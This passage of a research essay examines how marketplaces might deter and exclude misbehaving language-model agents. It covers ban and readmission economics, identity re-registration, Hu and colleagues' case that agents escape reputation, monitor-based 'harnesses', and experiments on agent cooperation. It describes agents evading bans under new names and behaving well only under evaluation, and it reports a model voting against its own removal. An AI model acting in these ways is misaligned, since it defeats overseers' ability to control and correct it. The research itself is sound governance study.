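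With a guarantee, the marketplace does not have to know what is inside the agent. Ramil and colleagues include such an arrangement in their design, where the human owner, in delegating to the agent, commits collateral in advance to back its actions. The guarantee should cover whatever runs under the agent's name, so that the operator cannot escape liability by replacing a component. A guaranteed agent may still misbehave, because a rich operator may treat occasional payouts as a business expense or an honest one may be wrong about its own repair.

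### Terms of return in the running game

However good the evidence, an excluded agent will submit to these checks only if its old name is worth more than a new one. Suppose that the marketplace detects every defection, trusts newcomers, and charges C for a new identity. At the start of the next round, an excluded agent that is still active can pay C and cooperate under a new name, which is worth 10 − C. It can also wait out a ban of k rounds, bear a readmission cost A, and cooperate under its old name. A can include testing fees and income lost during probation. The agent will keep its old name if

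wᵏ × (10 − A) > 10 − C

The terms also have to deter defection in the first place. Let L be the total that an agent loses by returning under its old name, so that L = 10 − wᵏ × (10 − A). L must exceed the same threshold as an identity cost, about 1.11. The old name is worth more than a new one if L is less than C. Both conditions hold if

1.11 < L < C

The table applies this to an identity cost of 1.5, which makes a new name worth 8.5.

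| Terms of return | Value of the old name | Loss (L) | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-round ban | 9.00 | 1.00 | Defects, then returns under its old name |
| One-round ban and a readmission cost of 0.3 | 8.73 | 1.27 | Stays honest, and returns under its old name if excluded by mistake |
| Two-round ban | 8.10 | 1.90 | Stays honest, but re-registers if excluded by mistake |

A marketplace could therefore ban an offender for one round and charge it 0.3 for the tests. An agent that defected again after every return would expect to earn about 9.2 in total, less than the 10 it could get by staying honest. Under the two-round ban, an agent that defected because of a fault would come back as a newcomer. The marketplace would have no reason to test it, and the record of the fault would stay under its old name.

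If C is below 1.11, no terms of return satisfy both conditions. Dues count towards C, so a marketplace that sets newcomers' dues at the lowest level that deters cheating makes the two limits coincide. It would have to raise the dues slightly, which would also burden honest newcomers, to make offenders prefer returning under their old names.

The marketplace can ban an agent for longer if the agent gets a good record back afterwards. Suppose a newcomer earns only 0.5 a round for its first five rounds, while customers are still learning to trust it. Over those rounds it loses an expected 2.05 compared with an agent that has its old record back. Adding the charge of 1.5 raises C to 3.55, so the marketplace can ban an established agent for up to four rounds before a new name becomes more attractive.

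Readmission works only if the agent's record still counts when it returns. Cancelling a thief's entire record deters theft more than adding one bad rating, but it also makes the old name worth no more than a new one. The marketplace could instead suspend the record during the ban and restore it, with the offence marked, after the agent has met the conditions for readmission. Customers would also have to trust the restored record, or the agent would still do better under a new name.

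C also limits how much the marketplace can increase the penalty for repeat offences. Groups in Solda and Villeval's experiment voted to exclude members for longer if they had repeatedly taken more than average, but those members could not change their identifying numbers. When identities are replaceable, an agent that would lose more than C for a third offence will abandon its name. Penalties can keep rising only if they apply to an operator who cannot get another credential.

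These terms assume that the agent will cooperate once it is back. An agent might instead defect on its next partner whatever the terms, perhaps because its operator plans to shut it down afterwards. The marketplace could require a deposit of 2 at readmission and return it after a period of honest dealing. Such an agent would then gain 2 by defecting but forfeit the deposit. But with C at 1.5, it can buy a new name, defect and keep 0.5, so it will never apply for readmission.

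The deposit would keep such a cheat out of the readmission process, but the cheat could still return to the market under a new identity. Preventing that would require an identity cost above 2 or a credential the operator cannot replace. Without either, a low rate of repeat offences among readmitted agents would be weak evidence that excluded agents reform, because those most likely to reoffend would be trading as newcomers.

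## Testing whether exclusion deters language-model agents

A ban deters only if the prospect of it changes behavior. Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026) argue in *Dissociative Identity* that the prospect of a ban cannot change how a language-model agent behaves, and that reputation is therefore the wrong tool for governing agents.

Hu and colleagues describe reputation as a loop. A group observes how a member behaves, rewards or punishes it, and records the result under the member's name. Later partners check this record before dealing with the member. The loop depends on eight conditions. People meet them more or less automatically because each person has a single body that lasts, suffers and is hard to copy. The table lists each condition and why Hu and colleagues think agents fail it.

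| Condition | Why agents fail it |
|---|---|
| The rated party persists | The operator can replace the model, instructions, tools or memory behind a name |
| Past behaviour predicts future behaviour | A prompt can change an agent's persona, and the persona drifts in long conversations |
| The same parties meet again | The name may be the same while the agent behind it is different |
| Both sides remember | Use does not alter the model's weights, and the operator can wipe or edit stored memories |
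| Others can observe behaviour | An agent may behave well under evaluation and differently elsewhere |
| Losing reputation hurts | Punishment leaves no lasting change in the agent |
| A new identity is expensive | A copy costs almost nothing |
| Others learn from the punishment | Each agent works within its own context and does not see what happened to the rest |

The title refers to dissociative identity disorder, in which one person has two or more distinct personality states. Courts have never settled how to assign responsibility for what one of these states did. Hu and colleagues say agents are a harder case because their versions don't share a body.

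One thought experiment is a "virtual jail", in which someone writes into an agent's context that it has been punished for misconduct. The agent may then express regret and promise to reform, but the lesson disappears when the context is reset. Deleting the agent is no more effective, because the same configuration can be running again within seconds.

They also think that a reputation system can make matters worse. An agent can complete thousands of small jobs in a few hours, then use that record to win one large job and cheat on it. Somebody can imitate a trusted agent by training a copy on its answers, then run the copy under another name. And customers who see a high score may hand over more than they would without one.

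Hu and colleagues propose replacing reputation with constraints set in advance, which they call harnesses. A cryptographic link would tie each agent's identity to its exact configuration, and any change to that configuration would trigger a new evaluation and reset the agent's record. Monitors would compare the agent's actions with its declared purpose and restrict or stop it when the two diverged. Hu and colleagues leave open how small a change should count, which matters for an agent whose memory changes with every job.

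Like escrow, a constraint that blocks a harmful action works equally well against a new copy of an agent. But stopping an agent after it has misbehaved is a ban, which its operator can evade by starting another agent. The proposal therefore reduces the need for exclusion but does not remove it.

### Objections and replies

Companies protect their reputations even though they have no bodies. Hu and colleagues reply that a company's losses fall on people: shareholders lose money, employees lose jobs and executives may face prosecution. But if reputation works for companies because people bear the losses, it could work for agents for the same reason wherever an operator bears the loss.

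Hu and colleagues accept that holding operators responsible works today, when most agents have an identifiable operator, but they expect it to become harder. As agents delegate to other agents, the person at the end of the chain takes the blame for actions they barely understood or controlled. Eventually there may be nobody to blame, as with agents that other agents created or that kept running after their owners abandoned them. The researchers call this "principal erosion".

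They do not think better-behaved models are enough, because good behaviour belongs to one configuration, which the operator can change. They do not think models that keep learning after release are enough either. Such a model might learn from a ban, but its behaviour would also shift continually, so its record would be a less reliable guide to what it will do next. They answer the objection that human identity is fluid too by saying that nobody can copy a person, run the copies in parallel or reset a person to last week's state.

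Their most important concession is that large enough deposits could make mass registration unprofitable, though they say that economic regulation, rather than reputation, would then be the deterrent. A marketplace operator who wants to stop cheating can accept that description. The dues, fees and stakes discussed earlier are economic measures too, and they don't depend on what an agent feels.

### Who has to respond to the threat

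Even if an agent neither remembers a ban nor responds to it, its operator may. In the running game, an operator whose labelling agent is permanently banned loses an expected 9. The operator can respond by rewriting the agent's instructions or choosing a different model, and can do so before the first offence if the threat of a ban is credible. This works only if the operator receives the agent's earnings, expects to stay in the market, can tell which configurations are likely to cheat, and cannot easily return under a new identity. Credentials bound to operators are meant to prevent such returns.

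Deterrence can also work through selection, without anyone thinking ahead. Suppose that 1 per cent of the agents in a market run a configuration that always cheats, and that each configuration's share grows in proportion to its earnings. With fixed identities and permanent bans, a cheating agent earns 2 and an honest agent about 10, so one round of copying reduces the cheating agents' share to about 0.2 per cent. With free re-registration, a cheating agent earns 20, and one round raises their share from 1 per cent to about 2 per cent.

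Selection requires that configurations differ in how often they cheat, that bans lower a cheat's total earnings across all its names, and that a copied configuration behave as the original did. Hu and colleagues' argument has some force on the last requirement, because if a provider silently updates the underlying model, last month's earnings may not reliably predict the copy's behavior. The evolutionary models of exclusion described earlier all assume that strategies are copied exactly.

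The agent itself may respond to a rule in its prompt, even if it has never been banned or doesn't remember a ban. For this to happen, the marketplace must show the agent the rule when it makes its decision, and the agent must give weight to later earnings even if another instance will collect them. Hu and colleagues argue that deterrence needs expectations that last from one session to the next, but a marketplace could restate the penalty with every job offer.

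Experiments can show whether these routes work, but they measure different things. Some test whether agents exclude defectors, and others test whether agents cooperate more when threatened with exclusion. Neither kind of test shows whether an excluded agent cooperates after it returns.

### Whether agents shut out defectors

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six models in four games, including a prisoner's dilemma with each payoff 1 higher than in the running game. They told each agent to maximise its own points. In the reputation version, agents changed partners every round and saw what their new partner had done in the last three rounds. After each round, there was an 80 per cent chance of another. Agents could not refuse to play, so the only way to shun a bad partner was to defect.

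When a partner had defected in its previous round, agents defected against it 80 to 100 per cent of the time. But they also cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no history. A marketplace of such agents would be easy to exploit through re-registration, because they would treat a partner with no record better than one with a good record, and even honest agents would have little reason to keep their names.

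*SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) found a more sensible pattern in single-round games with strangers who had public scores from −5 to +5. It tested three small reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and two small models trained mainly to follow instructions. The reasoning models cooperated 53 percentage points more often with high-scoring partners than with low-scoring ones, and the other models 37 points more often. In the gossip experiment by Zhu and colleagues, agents also ended up refusing to help persistent defectors. So agents can act on a bad record, though how they treat a good or empty one seems to depend on the game and the model.

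Agents are much less dependable when they have to pay to punish someone. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play a 15-round public goods game. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and chose between two groups, only one of which allowed sanctions. Members of that group could spend a token to give another member one token or to take three away.

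In the human study that inspired this design, participants punished 1.66 times for every reward. All the models in the experiment rewarded more often than they punished, with between 0.00 and 0.88 punishments per reward. Llama-3.3-70B contributed an average of 18.7 of its 20 tokens and almost never punished. The reasoning model o1-mini averaged 5.4 tokens and contributed five or fewer in 69 per cent of its decisions. A group that prefers to reward good members can still cooperate, but it has little protection against a defector who doesn't need the rewards.

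Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues showed each agent's behaviour to the others under a random label that changed every round. Agents therefore could not track a free-rider from one round to the next, and could punish it only in the round in which it offended. This resembles a market in which everybody constantly changes names, except that the agents did not choose to change labels and had no record to escape.

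When agents punish, they may punish high contributors more than low contributors, as some did in the public goods game in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*. With models of 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, punishment rose by 0.62, 0.54 and 0.41, respectively, for each extra token the target had contributed. With 3 billion parameters, punishment hardly depended on the contribution, and with 32 billion it fell by 0.25 per extra token.

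People who punish generous players are often retaliating against those who punished them, but the agents were not. How much punishment an agent received in one round was almost unrelated to how much it gave in the next, and two of the three models that targeted generous players already did so in the first round. This targeting also changed with the wording of the instructions, and the software recorded any answer it couldn't read as no punishment. The results are therefore too uncertain to conclude that models of a particular size punish cooperators, but a marketplace should check who its agents punish before giving them the power to exclude anyone.

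### Voting to exile a member

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), five agents shared a simulated fishery for up to 12 rounds. In each round they caught fish, discussed rules, wrote proposed laws as short computer programs and voted on them. Voters could see from a test run what each law would do. Each agent needed seven units of fish per round and left the game permanently if it ran short with no savings. In the harshest version, the fishery could sustain a total catch of only 28 units per round, while the group needed 35.

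In the main experiment, eight models made 2,171 proposals. Exile laws, meaning those whose test run listed somebody for removal, made up 16.9 per cent of the proposals. Voters passed only 1.6 per cent of these exile laws, compared with 35.4 per cent of proposed limits on catches.

How a law presented removal mattered a lot. Rehm took a law from one of the games, varied when it would remove someone and what voters saw, and collected 2,382 usable votes.

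| What the vote was about | Share in favour |
|---|---|
| Immediate removal, with the victim named | 8.3% |
| Later removal, with the future victim named | 32.6% |
| Later removal, with nobody named | 54.7% |

A misunderstanding does not explain the difference, since two-thirds of the agents voting on the delayed, nameless version mentioned the removal in their explanations. The name alone does not explain it either. In a follow-up, 15 per cent of votes favoured an immediate removal that mentioned only "1 agent", compared with 55 per cent for a delayed one.

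A marketplace that wants agents to approve its bans should therefore ask them to adopt a general rule before anyone has broken it, and should then enforce that rule automatically. If it holds a vote on each offender instead, it may exclude almost nobody.

However, these exile laws mostly responded to a shortage of fish, and the agents they removed had often done nothing wrong, so reluctance to vote for removal was often a good trait. In a further experiment with 5,760 votes on one fixed law, Rehm told some agents that removal required a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning. The law met none of these conditions, and support for removing another agent fell by 28 percentage points. Telling agents that the removed agent would not survive reduced support by only 10 points. This suggests that agents pay attention to procedure, but a better test would use a law aimed at a proven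 cheat, which the experiment did not include.

Agents also resisted rules that might apply to themselves. Qwen 3.5 122B voted for its own proposals 85 per cent of the time when they turned out to remove another agent, but 3 per cent of the time when they turned out to remove Qwen itself. An agent can therefore vote as though it would rather avoid exclusion, whatever it feels about it. But a single sentence could reverse this preference. In the fixed-law experiment, when the fishery could not feed everyone, agents accepted their own removal 91 per cent of the time after a reminder of their duty to the community and 2.5 per cent of the time after a prompt to pursue their own interest.

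### Whether the threat raises cooperation

The best human evidence for comparison comes from *Gossip and Ostracism Promote Cooperation in Groups* (Feinberg, Willer and Schultz, 2014). The study tested 216 people in nine sessions of 24. Participants played in groups of four, and each decided how many of ten points to put into a fund that was doubled and split equally among the group. They moved to a new group after each of six rounds, and no two people met twice within a game.

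Everyone played a basic game and two variations. In the gossip game, participants could send a note about one member of their group to that person's next partners. In the other variation, the new partners could also vote to exclude one member for a round. Exclusion took two votes, and an excluded person earned nothing that round.

Cross, Haber and Yamins (2025), in *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*, repeated the experiment in five runs of 24 GPT-4o agents. They gave each agent a persona, such as a charity director or a ruthless executive, and prompted it to think about how the others would behave. When this did not reproduce the human results, they tried also prompting each agent either to work out how to maximise its own long-term earnings or to reflect on its emotions. The table shows average contributions over six rounds, out of a possible 60.

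| Players | Basic game | Gossip | Gossip and exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 17.5 | 29.8 | 42.9 |
| GPT-4o with personas | 27.4 | 35.5 | 36.7 |
| The same, prompted to maximise earnings | 12.5 | 30.4 | 35.8 |
| The same, prompted to reflect on emotions | 29.1 | 36.8 | 34.6 |

Exclusion raised human contributions by 13 points beyond the effect of gossip, even though Feinberg and colleagues counted an excluded person's contribution as zero. Part of this gain may have come from removing people who gave little, which made it safer for the rest to contribute. But the threat of exclusion also raised contributions. In the first round, before anyone could be excluded, people contributed 6.8 points in the game with exclusion, 6.0 in the game with gossip alone and 4.9 in the basic game.

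The possibility of exclusion clearly raised the simulated agents' contributions only when the prompt directed them to their own earnings, and then by about 5 points. Without that prompt, agents contributed generously anyway, and the vote seemed to have almost no effect on them. The earnings prompt also more than halved contributions in the basic game, so an operator who tells an agent to maximise earnings may get one that cheats more when nobody can punish it but is also more responsive to the threat of exclusion.

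Cross and colleagues chose the extra prompt because the earlier version had failed to match human behavior, so the match is weaker evidence than a correct prediction made in advance. Their simulation shows that GPT-4o can respond to the threat of exclusion, but it doesn't show that agents in a market usually will. Even the best version missed one of the six human patterns they sought, because contributions in the gossip game stayed level instead of falling.

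A stated consequence can affect an agent that has no experience of it. In some single-round games, Jung and colleagues told agents that future opponents would see their choice, and in others that nobody would. Telling agents that their choice would be seen raised cooperation by 11.6 percentage points among the reasoning models and by 3.9 points among the others. Each game ended after one choice, so the agents could not have learned from punishment or suffered it in a later round. This counts against the claim that deterrence needs lasting memory, although an 11.6-point rise is far from full deterrence.

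Tewolde and colleagues found less encouraging results for a large market. They scored each arrangement on a scale where 0 is what agents earn if everyone defects and 1 is what they earn if everyone cooperates.

| Arrangement | Average score | Score after selection |
|---|---|---|
| A single game | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated games with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Changing partners, with the partner's record | 0.32 | Not tested |
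| Changing partners, with a fuller record | 0.23 | Not tested |

The agents almost always defected in a single game, so any cooperation in the other rows probably depends on what might happen later. They cooperated much more when the partner they might cheat would be the one to respond. In theory, group punishment should also have deterred defection. In the running game, with a continuation probability of 0.8, a player who defects gains 1 but loses an expected 4 if everyone then shuns them permanently.

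Adding the histories of a partner's earlier partners to the records lowered the score. Clark and colleagues had shown that such context can help a group tell a cheat from someone who justifiably defected against a cheat, but these agents apparently could not use it. If the same is true elsewhere, a marketplace should interpret the context itself and give agents a simple verdict on each partner.

The selection column supports the idea that markets can discourage defection even if individual agents do not learn. Tewolde and colleagues started with equal shares of the six models and let the more successful ones spread for 1,000 steps. The average score rose to 0.99 in repeated games, but in single games selection eliminated the more cooperative models. They could not run this calculation for changing partners, where an agent's score depends on the whole mixed population. The result therefore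 covers only the easiest case, in which pairs remember each other under fixed names.

The agents' cooperation also did not follow the continuation probability as theory predicts. When Tewolde and colleagues varied this probability between 0.7 and 0.9 in the prisoner's dilemma, agents with changing partners cooperated more when another round was less likely, while the probability made little difference for agents with fixed partners. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, the 32-billion-parameter model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end than when it lasted ten rounds, but smaller models did not respond to this difference. The 32-billion-parameter model also generally kept contributing in a known final round.

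These agents seem to recognise the kind of game they are in without calculating what the next round is worth. If so, a marketplace cannot assume that a five-round ban will deter them more than a two-round ban, even if the expected loss is much larger. Telling agents what they would lose may help. Jung and colleagues added one sentence reminding agents that the best move in a single round may not give the highest total. Over 30-round games, this widened the gap between Qwen3-8B's cooperation rates with generous and exploitative opponents from 53 to 80 percentage points. The reminder did not help the instruction-following model they tried.

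### After a return

In Feinberg and colleagues' experiment, people who were excluded for a round contributed 2.86 points more when they returned than in the round before their exclusion, while others increased their contributions by 0.26 over the same period. Those who had given little had more room to improve, so the comparison probably overstates the effect. Still, participants who gave less than half their points in the first round raised their average contribution from 2.7 points to 7.8 by the sixth. Solda and Villeval found that returning members can also retaliate, particularly if they think the group chose to be harsh.

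None of these experiments produced a comparable figure for language-model agents. Cross and colleagues report average contributions but not how often agents excluded one another or what the excluded agents did next. The fixed law that Rehm put to a vote removed an agent permanently. Agents in the other experiments could punish or defect but could not exclude another agent and later readmit it.

The missing evidence matters because Hu and colleagues' argument is strongest when excluded agents return. A rule in the prompt can deter an agent that has never broken it, but a ban can reform an agent only if something from the offence carries over to its return. The agent's notes might carry over, if its operator keeps them. Otherwise the returning agent is the same program that cheated before, and any improvement has to come from the operator.

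### A test with replaceable names

None of these experiments let an excluded agent choose to return under a new name, so they do not test the main threat to exclusion. The running game would suit such a test because it gives clear predictions. One agent at a time would play with scripted partners who cooperate with everyone except those under a ban, with a 90 per cent chance of another round after each one. The platform would detect every defection and enforce every ban, so the result would not depend on whether other players were willing to punish.

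The experiment would test every combination of three identity rules and two exclusion rules. Agents would either keep one fixed name, be able to take new names for free, or be able to take new names for 1.5 points each. A defector would either be banned permanently or be excluded for one round and then lose 0.3 points if it returned under its old name. The table shows what an agent that maximised its total earnings would do.

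| Identity | Permanent ban | One-round ban and a charge of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Cooperates, and stays out if banned by mistake | Cooperates, and returns after the ban |
| Free to replace | Defects and changes its name every round | Defects and changes its name every round |
| Replaced for 1.5 | Cooperates, but buys a new name if banned by mistake | Cooperates, and keeps its old name if banned by mistake |

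A seventh condition with no exclusion would show how much the agent cooperates without that threat. If it cooperates just as much there as under a permanent ban with fixed names, the ban is not deterring defection.

The main measure would be the share of agents that defect in their first dealing, since every run includes a first dealing. The experimenter would need about 80 runs per condition, or 560 per model, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 20 to 40 per cent between two conditions. The experimenter could compare free with fixed names to measure how much deterrence depends on names that last, and priced with free names to test whether a charge restores it.

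Few agents would face a ban in the conditions where deterrence works, so the platform would have to cause some bans itself. In half of the runs, it could change a cooperative move to a defection in the second round, after telling all agents that moves occasionally go wrong. The experimenter could see whether a wrongly banned agent waits out the ban or takes a new name, and whether it cooperates afterwards. The experimenter should keep these results separate from those for agents that defected on purpose, because a marketplace operator would want to encourage wrongly banned agents to return and discourage deliberate defectors from doing so.

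The instructions need as much care as the payoffs. An agent might decline a new name because it regards changing names as dishonest, or take one only because the prompt draws attention to it. One sentence moved the votes in Rehm's experiment by almost 90 points, so the experimenter should describe the option of changing names in several neutral ways. The experimenter should also tell some agents to maximise earnings across all their names and give others no goal.

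Two further changes would directly test Hu and colleagues' argument. The experimenter could erase the agent's memory after each round in some runs and leave the penalty out of the prompt in others. If memoryless agents defect less when the prompt states the penalty, deterrence does not require them to remember being punished. Erasing an agent's notes about a ban just before it returns would show whether any reform in its behavior depends on those notes.

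Testing the effects of operator choice and selection requires a longer experiment. After each set of runs, a person could compare the earnings of several configurations and choose which to use next. In another version, a program could copy configurations in proportion to their earnings. Both versions need to add up each configuration's earnings across every name it has used, as a real operator would. If new names are free, cheating configurations should spread even if most agents began by cooperating.

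Scripted partners trust every newcomer, so they cannot show how re-registration affects honest newcomers. Testing that would require markets of perhaps twenty language-model agents each. After every round, each agent would have a 10 per cent chance of leaving and being replaced by a newcomer. The experimenter would know which newcomers were returning cheats, but the other agents would not. The experimenter would measure how often agents cooperate with honest newcomers and with veterans in good standing, and how much newcomers earn in their first five rounds. Agents in the same market influence one another, so each market would count as a single observation.

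Theory predicts that when new identities are free, agents will become suspicious of newcomers once they have met enough defectors returning under new names. But the agents tested by Tewolde and colleagues treated partners without a history better than partners who had just cooperated. If agents in these markets do the same, newcomers will do well at first, whether they are honest or are defectors who have changed identities.
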